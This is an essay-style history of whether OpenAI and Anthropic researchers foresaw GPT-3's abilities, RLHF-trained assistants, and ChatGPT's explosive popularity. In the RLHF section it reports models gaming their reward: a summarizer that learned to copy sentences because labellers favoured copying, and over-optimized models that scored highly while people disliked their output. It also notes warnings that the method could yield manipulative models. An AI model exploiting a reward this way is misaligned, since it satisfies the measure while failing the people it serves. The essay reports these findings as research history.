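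By this time many of GPT-3's builders, including Amodei, Kaplan and Tom Brown, had left OpenAI for Anthropic and were among Ganguli's co-authors. Two years after GPT-3, the people with the best claim to have foreseen it were arguing that labs could predict a model's general performance but not its specific abilities. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. They added that a model's creators may not know most of what it can do, even after training it.

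OpenAI may not have predicted that GPT-3 could write code. Brown and colleagues invented some tasks for the paper, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, so they evidently thought a language model might manage them. But none of their nine groups of tests covered programming. After the release, independent researchers told the *New York Times* they were surprised by GPT-3's ability to program, according to Big Technology (2025), a newsletter that profiled Amodei. OpenAI's staff may have noticed this ability earlier, but they would probably have tested it if they had expected it to be a major use.

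The breadth of GPT-3's abilities also surprised experts after it was trained. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop whose participants thought it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a bigger model and more data. They were surprised even though the smooth fall in the loss had been public for a year by then.

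### Were the jumps real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. According to the summary of their argument in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all-or-nothing scores jump even though the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

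Addition shows how this could work. If the model has a 22% chance of getting each digit of a three-digit answer right, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about 1% of the time, since 0.22³ is about 0.01. With 43% of digits right, it will get about 8% of whole answers right, and with 93%, about 80%. These whole-answer scores are close to the real ones, but the rise in per-digit accuracy from 22% to 43% to 93% looks much less sudden.

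In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, a 2023 interview, Amodei similarly says that a model's chance of producing the right sum may climb from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 long before it starts getting sums right. If so, OpenAI, unlike outsiders without access to the models, could in principle have predicted arithmetic by measuring these tiny probabilities in its smaller models. But Amodei also says that when he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, it was very hard to predict when models would learn arithmetic or coding.

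Some researchers reject the objection. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some of the smooth scores measure the wrong thing. One of these is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a multiple-choice test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each would average 1.02. A model that always gives every option 25% would score 0.75. The second model scores better, though neither has learned anything about the questions.

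On this view, a good score has to measure whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and some abilities still improve suddenly on such a score. According to a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), these abilities appear once the loss falls to a tipping point, which remains even when smooth scores are used. That would make the loss more useful for forecasting, but only for someone who already knew the tipping point.

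Both sides are probably right about some tasks, but the dispute matters less for judging foresight than it seems. A smooth score helps only if someone thinks of the task, measures it in small models, and works out how high the score must go before the skill becomes useful, since a sum with even one wrong digit is still wrong.

### Did Dario Amodei see it coming?

Amodei is often said to have foreseen all this, and he has a better claim than most. He says in the 2023 interview with Patel that he formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. While building a speech recogniser at Baidu, he noticed that it kept improving in a regular way as he added layers, data and training time. At first he assumed this applied only to speech. Then he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn", and he came to think the pattern was general.

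Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amodei and others at Baidu as showing power-law improvements in speech recognition from more data. OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018) in May 2018, a month before GPT-1. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) credits it to Amodei and Danny Hernandez. *AI and compute* cautiously stated the central idea behind GPT-3, that within many current domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance".

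The same post was less accurate about how much compute labs would use. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and warned against being confident that this trend would end in the short term. A later forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimated that this compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, rather than the roughly ten times the old trend implied. Amodei and Hernandez had hedged, so this isn't quite a failed prediction, but anyone who relied on the trend would have expected training runs hundreds of times larger than GPT-3's by 2021.

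The best-known evidence for Amodei's foresight is a document he calls "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In the 2026 interview with Patel, he says it argued that clever techniques matter very little and that only about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a goal that can keep scaling, and two things related to numerical stability. He says he has seen little since then that conflicts with it.

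Amodei doesn't appear to have published the document, so its contents are known only from his later descriptions. The date is also slightly uncertain. He places it in 2017 but says GPT-1, which was released in June 2018, had just come out. He may have been thinking of the period when Alec Radford was developing GPT-1, or he may have the year wrong. The difference matters a little, because by mid-2018 there was much more evidence that language models were worth scaling up.

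Even if the document says exactly what he remembers, at most he predicted that some very large model trained on broad data would do well, which is not a prediction of GPT-3. He points out that the document covered robotics and game-playing systems as well as language models. He told Patel in 2023 that Radford's work on GPT-1 convinced him about language, because a model that had learned to predict text was "halfway to everywhere" and needed only a little tuning to do many other things.

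He also remembers being much less sure than his reputation suggests. In 2026 he said that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing", though he thought it far more likely than other people did. He seems to have meant a 50% chance that scaling would lead to extremely capable AI, but this isn't entirely clear. Since hindsight bias would push him towards remembering more confidence, the figure deserves some trust.

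OpenAI's spending on GPT-3 fits this mixture of belief and doubt. Big Technology reports that the company gave Amodei 50–60% of its compute for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars. When Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, they estimated its effect because retraining the model would have cost too much.

OpenAI's decision to commit half its compute to GPT-3 shows that it didn't think the project was hopeless, but not that anyone expected the model to have the abilities it did. By early 2020 the scaling law had made it very likely that a larger model would have a lower loss, so the main risk was that a lower loss would not be worth much. Ganguli and colleagues later wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models for roughly this reason, since developers can expect broad improvement even if they can't say which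 tasks will benefit.

Amodei's expectations after GPT-3 were less accurate. He told Patel in 2023 that when he first looked at the model, he thought it had already captured the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making models much bigger. He was surprised by how much further scaling went. "I was not prescient," he said, adding that he had been wrong about most things, but that being right about 10% of them was enough to put someone well ahead.

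### How OpenAI described GPT-3

OpenAI was fairly restrained in public. The GPT-3 paper calls the results "promising" and lists the tests on which the model struggled. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a service that let selected developers send text to its models and receive a continuation. It said they could try the service on "virtually any English language task", and invited them to help explore the technology's strengths and limits. The invitation was partly marketing, but it also fits with OpenAI not yet knowing everything the model could do.

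Developers then found many uses for GPT-3. By August, Synced (2020) was reporting on a list that included a spreadsheet function, a recipe creator and a tool for writing comedy sketches. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

Sam Altman tried to lower expectations in July, writing on Twitter that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. He said that the model was impressive but had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He added that AI would change the world, but that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse".

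Altman could have made this comment without underestimating GPT-3. A commenter in the forum discussion *Sam Altman and Ezra Klein on the AI Revolution* recalls that some people were overhyping the model, and thinks Altman was responding to them. Altman also had a commercial reason to prevent disappointment among new customers. Taken literally, his comment was a correct forecast that later models would matter much more than GPT-3, though he didn't say when they would arrive or what form they would take.

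## Did the researchers behind human-feedback training expect it to produce general assistants?

Some of them did by December 2021, when a group at Anthropic published a plan to work towards a general assistant. Earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) dealt with simulated robots, video games and summaries, and mentioned conversation only as a possible later use. The researchers seem to have understood fairly early that the method could make language models more helpful, but they were slower to see how much a chat assistant would matter commercially.

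GPT-3 made the problem they were working on more pressing, because someone who simply typed a question might get more questions back.

### How comparisons become training

In RLHF, a person reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people could compare two things consistently much more easily than they could give each one a consistent score. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score of its own. If answers A and B have the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the reward model's probability that a person will pick A is

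P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The reward model's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the person's choice. Suppose it scores A at 2 and B at 1, which gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, in which case training raises B's score and lowers A's. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings, which use the same formula on a different scale, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

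Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the reward model has seen only a narrow range of text and may give a high score to something absurd. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = *r* − β × ln(*p*_tuned / *p*_original)

Here *p*_tuned and *p*_original are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain. The original model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a certain piece of sensible advice, which scores 2, and a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain string of compliments, which scores 3. If β is 0.2 and the tuned model gives each answer a 10% chance, then after the penalty the advice scores 2 − 0.2 × ln(10), or 1.54, and the compliments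 score 3 − 0.2 × ln(100,000), or 0.70, so training will favour the advice.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the result this process would reach if training were perfect. The tuned model would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. In the example, the advice would end up about 67 times as likely as the compliments. With a β of 0.05, the compliments would instead be almost 50,000 times as likely as the advice.

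The formula also shows that RLHF, done this way, changes how often a model gives each answer but can't add an answer the model had no chance of giving. How good an assistant it could produce therefore depended heavily on the original model, and in 2017 no language model was nearly good enough. Anyone predicting then that RLHF would produce general assistants also had to predict something like GPT-3.

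### From backflips to summaries

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind ran their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, not language. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned to move almost as well as robots trained on the true score. On several Atari games, the results fell short of ordinary training even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and nobody had to write a formula for what counts as a backflip.

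The stated purpose of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was to communicate complex goals to reinforcement-learning systems, such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The paper connected this to the worry that an AI system might pursue a goal its designers had specified badly. It also estimated that training on one Atari game took about $36 of human labour and about $25 of computing, so feedback was already nearly as cheap as compute. This was good evidence that the method was feasible, but a reader would have had to make a big leap to get from it to a general assistant.

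Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The method worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's cheerful or vivid story continuations to the original model's between 86% and 88% of the time. It did much worse on summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had become what the researchers call a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

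For Reddit posts, the labellers chose the copied summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time. This worried Ziegler and colleagues, who suspected that some labellers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy. The labellers liked summaries even better when a program simply took the first three sentences of the text. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

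A programming error once reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. They had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so by morning the model was writing only sexually explicit text.

Ziegler and colleagues call their results "mixed", but they were the first in this line of work to say clearly that human feedback might matter for conversation. They argue that learning from human preferences in language is important for both capability and safety. On capability, they single out dialogue, because the goal of a conversation is hard to define without the person taking part in it. On safety, they wanted to build towards more ambitious methods, in which AI systems would help people judge answers too difficult to judge alone. The idea that RLHF could improve chatbots was therefore in print more than three years before ChatGPT, but they presented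 it as a research direction, without predicting when it would happen.

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported good summaries. The researchers used larger models in the style of GPT-3, collected comparisons in batches, and kept in close touch with the labellers. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but most of it remained after the researchers corrected for length.

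They also tested the effect of optimizing a model too heavily for the reward. A little tuning improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually people disliked the summaries that the reward model scored highest. The drift penalty was therefore essential.

Stiennon and colleagues write that long-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their work. They list dialogue first among other possible uses of the method, followed by translation, question answering, speech and music. They also warn that the method could produce models that manipulate people or "induce dependence of humans on the technology", and that it could contribute to large job losses. They give no probabilities, but the warnings show that by September 2020 they were thinking about effects far beyond summarization.

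### The assistant as a laboratory

The clearest dated record comes from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. Almost a year before ChatGPT's release, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) argued in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that large language models were already capable enough for researchers to start building towards a "general-purpose, text-based assistant" that would be helpful, honest and harmless. They showed a simple interface in which a user could ask for help with any text-based task and choose the better of two replies.

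They found that making a fairly good assistant took surprisingly little. When they put 14 made-up conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message, a large language model continued in the role of the assistant. It often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The long prompt made small models worse at other tasks but barely affected large ones.

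Askell and colleagues then compared imitation, in which a model copies good examples, with preference modelling, which is how a reward model learns. Preference modelling did much better when answers could be ranked from bad to good, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong. The researchers predicted that reinforcement learning would improve roughly in line with the reward model, and that it could beat imitation on some problems. Three months later, OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could beat imitation.

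But they wanted the assistant mainly as a research tool. People can ask a general assistant anything, so it can fail in many ways, and the researchers thought this would give a fuller picture of what was going wrong. They also hoped to learn something even from persistent failure, which would support the case for more caution in building larger models. Their paper is strong evidence that they expected a general assistant to be feasible. It hardly discusses whether anyone would pay for one, but researchers writing for other researchers would often leave this out even if they had thought about it.

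### How good was InstructGPT?

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned versions of GPT-3. The training had three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 31,000 other prompts, using the reward and the drift penalty described above. They also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because without it the tuned model got worse at several standard tests.

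The small model that beat GPT-3 was the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows how often labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3, to other models of that size.

| Opponent | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers | 73% |
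| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The small model could beat GPT-3 because GPT-3 often didn't treat the prompt as a request. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote a list of other story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The result doesn't mean that 1.3 billion parameters could hold as much knowledge or skill as 175 billion.

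Two of the researchers held a competition in which each spent an hour looking for the prompt that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 without the winning prompt and 71% against GPT-3 with it. On the reward model's scale, those are leads of 1.7 and 0.9 points, so an hour's work on a prompt closed about half the gap, although preferences don't always add up this neatly. Even the small InstructGPT still beat GPT-3 with the better prompt.

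InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text (21% of the time, compared with 41%). It could still give silly answers, such as offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It also followed most harmful instructions, because the researchers had prioritized helpfulness during training.

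### Did they expect an effect of that size?

Ouyang and colleagues don't report any prediction they made beforehand, so we can only consider what they had reason to expect. Four of them had also worked on the 2020 summarization study, where feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did. In 2022, feedback beat a hundredfold increase, partly because the larger model was a weaker opponent. It was GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions, whereas the larger model in 2020 had at least learned to imitate good summaries.

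Before the final tests, the team had also seen customers use a weaker version of InstructGPT. OpenAI had already put versions trained only by imitation on its service for developers, and most of the prompts in the study came from people using them. The team very likely expected labellers to prefer the full version to plain GPT-3, and may well have expected a large margin. But there is no sign that anyone predicted the smallest model would beat GPT-3.

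They did see that the result had commercial value. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues worked at a lab famous for training larger models, but they concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, it was currently more cost-effective to spend more on aligning existing ones.

Access to customers also gave OpenAI's researchers an advantage over outside researchers, who could have known the algorithm just as well without knowing what people wanted from it. The public collections in the table consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as sorting texts into categories or answering factual questions. Only about 18% of OpenAI's customers' prompts were tasks like these, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

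But the same data may have misled OpenAI about chat, which made up only 8.4% of the prompts. The customers were mostly developers, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. They typed into a box designed for completing text. Their prompts alone would make conversation seem a fairly minor use, well behind brainstorming.

### What Schulman and Christiano remember

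John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT and led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in 2024 that GPT-2 hadn't completely convinced him that language models would revolutionise everything. He said that he and his team turned to them only after GPT-3. They first approached chat through WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser. People tend to ask follow-up questions, and the system sometimes needs to ask what they meant, so he says it was clear after the first version that the next one should be conversational.

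Chat still wasn't OpenAI's main project. According to Schulman, the lab gave priority to models that followed single instructions, as InstructGPT did, because those were the models it was selling. When it first tuned GPT-4 this way in 2022, the results were so good that "people forgot about chat for a little while". Schulman led ChatGPT, and his account flatters GPT-4 but not his own foresight, which makes it more believable. It also fits the small share of chat in the 2022 paper.

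Schulman's team found that chat was a clearer task than following instructions. The instruction models had to complete a text helpfully, which was poorly defined for both the labellers and the model. With chat, people already had an intuition about how a helpful robot should behave, so they gave more consistent feedback and the model developed a more coherent character. Schulman was also excited to find that fairly simple methods could reduce the model's tendency to make things up. He seems to have made both discoveries during the project.

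Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, remembers a different motive. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), written two months after ChatGPT's release, he says that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to break down for very capable systems and wanted to work on the fixes. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he had to show that the basic version worked.

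He also says he wanted from the beginning to apply the method to language models. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype with a recurrent network, but it didn't look promising enough to pursue. He planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, and says it took about 2.5 times as long as he expected. That roughly fits the publication of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues in September 2019. If he remembers the plan correctly, he had broader uses in mind than the 2017 work on robots and Atari games suggests.

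### A safety method that people wanted to buy

One argument that the researchers foresaw general assistants is that they had been trying to build one all along. Ouyang and colleagues define their goal as training models to act in accordance with the user's intention, which is a fair description of what people now want from an assistant. On this argument, the lab had worked towards that goal for five years, so achieving it should not have been a great surprise.

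But having an aim isn't the same as making a forecast. Medical researchers can work on a cure for decades without predicting that they will find one by a certain date. The researchers behind human-feedback training most wanted a method that would still help with much more capable systems. Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as part of a broader programme to align AI, and call RLHF a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems.

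The researchers worried that labs wouldn't adopt a method with a high "alignment tax", which is what they call the performance a model loses when a lab trains it to behave better. They were pleased to find that their method's tax was low. So they had thought about commercial use, but partly as an obstacle to getting companies to accept a safety method, even though their own measurements showed that customers were getting a much better product.

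In January 2023, Christiano still thought that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. One critic replied in the discussion below the essay that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic recalled arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. As the critic remembered it, Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would already have been working on RLHF.

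The critic admitted that they might be misremembering. If the account is right, an outsider judged the commercial importance of RLHF better than the person who had done most to develop it. The argument attributed to Christiano would be reasonable from an outsider, since competitors usually do notice large opportunities, but it is weaker from an insider, who may have evidence that competitors lack.

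Christiano has a point about imitation. Schulman told Patel that someone could have got fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, though people would have had to correct the model's own answers over several rounds. The 73% in the table suggests that reinforcement learning made a real difference, but a product that people prefer 73% of the time doesn't necessarily earn much more money. If Christiano and Schulman are right, RLHF mattered less to the success of assistants than its reputation suggests, and the researchers had less to foresee about the method than about the product.

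Christiano was too optimistic about the research that was supposed to come next. He expected that methods in which AI systems debate each other, or break a hard question into easier ones, would start giving interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models. He now says he was off by a factor of about 100.

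## Why did ChatGPT's popularity surprise the people who made it?

The people who built ChatGPT knew roughly what it could do, but most of them expected a small audience. Nearly all the staff guesses that journalists have reported were too low by a factor of at least ten, and some by more than a hundred. Before the launch, the team had little evidence of how the public would receive it, and that evidence was discouraging.

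### A shelved chatbot

OpenAI started building the chatbot in early 2022, partly as a research tool. One team thought conversation would give the model constant feedback on when it had done a good job, according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (*Fortune*, 2023). OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft developer conference that year and got almost no reaction, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*.

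The first testers were lukewarm too. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. The Verge describes a test with about 50 friends and family members. Nick Turley, who ran the product side, emailed each of them daily to ask how it was going. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalls that about 10% used the chatbot daily, which would be about five people, though he isn't sure of the figure. But two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

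The team later decided that these few heavy users had been a sign of lasting appeal, but that would have been hard to tell at the time. Five people out of 50 is compatible with a true share between about 3% and 22%, and friends of OpenAI staff are hardly typical of the public.

OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. According to *Forbes* (quoted in Willison, 2025), the company shelved the general chatbot that autumn in favour of these alternatives, and returned to it in November when the alternatives failed to catch on internally.

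OpenAI decided suddenly to release ChatGPT, according to a February 2023 *New York Times* column by Kevin Roose (reposted in full in Picciano 2023). The company had planned to release GPT-4, a much stronger model, in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an updated version of GPT-3. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also wanted public feedback to help improve GPT-4. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that the feared rival was Anthropic and that the rumour of its imminent release was false.

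The rumour probably affected the release date more than the decision to release, since OpenAI meant to release chatbots a few months later anyway. But the worry about being upstaged suggests that some executives expected a public chatbot to get noticed.

Accounts differ on who made the final decision to launch ChatGPT. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that John Schulman had the deciding vote, and that Sam Altman was also in favour. Altman describes it as his own decision. In quotations published by Keegan (2025), he remembers staff asking, "Why are you making us launch this?" and telling him it wasn't ready. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, remembers Altman strongly favouring "just trying it", according to OODA Loop. Schulman and Altman may both have pushed for the launch.

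The doubts lasted until the night before the launch. In a 2025 OpenAI podcast, Mark Chen, now the company's chief research officer, recalls that Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

### How wrong were the guesses?

*The Atlantic*, as quoted by Willison (2023), cites one OpenAI employee who said that colleagues had a betting pool on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. Hao reports guesses from a few thousand to tens of thousands of users by the first weekend, and says OpenAI prepared its servers for 100,000.

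ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The table compares each guess with that figure, and the last column gives the error in powers of ten. For Hao's range, "a few thousand" means 3,000 here and "tens of thousands" means 30,000.

| Account | Guess | Period | Too low by a factor of | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic | 100,000 at most | First week | 10 or more | 1 or more |
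| The Verge | Mostly 10,000–50,000 | Not stated | 20–100 | 1.3–2 |
| Hao, staff guesses | About 3,000–30,000 | By the weekend | 33–333 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Hao, servers | 100,000 | Not stated | 10 | 1 |

The guesses and the five-day count of a million users cover slightly different periods, but correcting for this doesn't change the overall result much. ChatGPT came out on a Wednesday, so "by the weekend" means three or four days, and Hao's guesses should be compared with a number somewhat below a million. If that number was half a million, the errors in those guesses are half as large, a reduction of 0.3 powers of ten. The betting pool covered the first week, two days longer than the five-day count, so its errors were probably a little larger than the table shows.

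The accounts conflict on whether the highest guess was 100,000 or a million. There may have been two separate exercises, a betting pool and a poll, or the person who said a million may have made a remark without placing a bet. One of the sources may also be misremembering. *The Atlantic* relied on a single employee a year later, and The Verge spoke to members of the team after two years, by which time the story of the colleague everyone had laughed at may have been exaggerated. The original dated Slack messages would settle the matter, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published them.

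The server figure may be the most informative, because preparing servers costs money. Engineers normally allow for more traffic than they expect, so the company probably expected fewer than 100,000 users. Even with that allowance, the capacity it planned seems to have been too small by a factor of ten.

ChatGPT kept growing after its first week. Roose reported that it had more than 30 million users after two months, citing two people who knew the figures. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered this more reliable than the widely repeated figure of 100 million, which came from a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users a year after launch and 300 million after two years. By August 2025 it had 700 million, according to Rachitsky in *Inside ChatGPT*. In September 2026 OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026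 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products.

### Optimists and doubters

Schulman and Fedus seem to have been the most hopeful of the researchers who have spoken about it. Both talked to *MIT Technology Review* about three months after the launch (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Schulman had expected the chatbot to feel intuitive to people and "to gain a following", but not to become mainstream. Fedus knew that many general-purpose chatbots had failed, but the private test had given him some confidence that people would enjoy this one.

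Others expected less. Brockman told Kahn that he was among those who didn't know whether it would work, and told *Forbes* that none of them had thought it was really useful. Kim recalls that the team expected either total indifference or active contempt. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that he and his colleagues still didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Schulman also said he had underestimated how much people would care about ChatGPT's politics.

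OpenAI's decisions before the launch fit its claim that ChatGPT's popularity was a surprise. The company has some reason to exaggerate that surprise, because an accidental hit makes it look more modest than a planned one would. But it released ChatGPT just before a holiday, which Turley told The Verge he would certainly not have wanted if he had known it would be a big deal. ChatGPT also had no waiting list, a choice that Rachitsky counts among the accidental decisions behind its success. In the OpenAI podcast, Turley says the company ran out of graphics chips and database connections, and that nothing was really set up to run a product. A company that expected millions of users would probably have bought more capacity, or at least limited sign-ups.

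Altman's expectations are harder to pin down. The best evidence is his launch-day thread, preserved by Willison, in which he wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think" and called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. He was right that language interfaces would matter, but he gave no numbers and didn't say that this demo would be the big deal. Six weeks later he said at a public event that he "would have expected maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". Taken literally, that means about 100,000 users in the first five days, equal to the highest guess in the betting pool.

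By January 2025 the story had become more flattering. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Future Under Sam Altman — And Donald Trump* (2025), the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, who had just interviewed Altman, recounts that staff complained during the first few days that ChatGPT wasn't taking off. Altman, who had watched many launches as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, noticed that usage was reaching a higher peak each day and a higher low each night. After about a week he told his colleagues that they didn't understand what they had.

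Altman may well have noticed the pattern, but the rest of this account is hard to reconcile with others. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, and Fedus says the team realised the next day that it was big. Turley remembers thinking on the first day that the dashboard was broken, on the second that this was a local craze in Japan, on the third that it was viral but would die off, and on the fourth that it would change the world. Altman is very unlikely to have needed a week to persuade people who had already seen a million users arrive.

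Andrew Mayne, who hosted the OpenAI podcast and worked at the company in 2022, remembers Altman saying at the Christmas party that interest was going to die down. Altman could have been trying to keep people calm. Roose reports that he asked Brockman that December to delete a tweet about reaching two million users, because he thought it unwise to advertise such fast growth. Altman is more modest in his essay *Reflections*, from the same month as the Bloomberg episode. He writes that OpenAI always knew "abstractly" that a tipping point would come, and was surprised that ChatGPT turned out to be it.

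### Judging the model instead of the product

Several of ChatGPT's makers explain their surprise by saying that it wasn't much of an advance. Schulman told Heaven that its scores on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models. Leike said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Those models had drawn little attention outside the industry, so anyone who judged ChatGPT by its abilities would have expected roughly the same response.

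GPT-3's service for developers had drawn tens of thousands of applications in about three months, so a researcher who treated ChatGPT as a similar release would have guessed roughly 10,000 to 50,000 users, in line with the actual guesses. The comparison was natural because, according to Lightcap, OpenAI largely thought of itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. But ChatGPT could also have been compared to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which had been a hit with consumers that summer.

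The comparison with GPT-3 left out everything except the model. ChatGPT was free, needed no programming and let people correct a misunderstanding by replying. OpenAI had also trained it on conversations, which Fedus says had a big positive effect. OpenAI had a hint that this would matter. In *Reflections*, Altman writes that the company had watched developers talk to its models on a test page and knew they really enjoyed it.

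But ease of use and price can't be the whole explanation, because the 50 testers had easy, free access to the chatbot and about nine in ten didn't use it every day. Meta's BlenderBot, another public chatbot, had flopped a few months earlier, so a chat window wasn't enough to make a weak model popular.

Brockman said the private testers were cool toward ChatGPT because they didn't know what to ask it. They had no examples from other people to follow. On the first day of the public release, users asked ChatGPT to debug code, write a recipe for healthy cookies and script an episode of *Seinfeld*, and Schulman watched screenshots fill his Twitter feed. Each screenshot gave other people another idea to try. If a lack of examples explains the testers' reaction, the public launch fixed that problem, and no test on 50 separate people could have shown that it would. This is an inference from the order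 of events, since nobody tested a public release without sharing, but it accounts for the testers' reaction better than ease of use or price does.

### Getting used to it

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who constantly work on these models forget how much the models can surprise outsiders. Chen says much the same in the OpenAI podcast, and Roose reports that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring.

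Their surprise is easy to believe, because many of the people who made ChatGPT had also been testing GPT-4, and ChatGPT must have looked outdated by comparison. Sutskever's ten questions illustrate this. A researcher who has seen a better system notices the five bad answers, while someone who has never had a computer answer a hard question may be more impressed by the five good ones.

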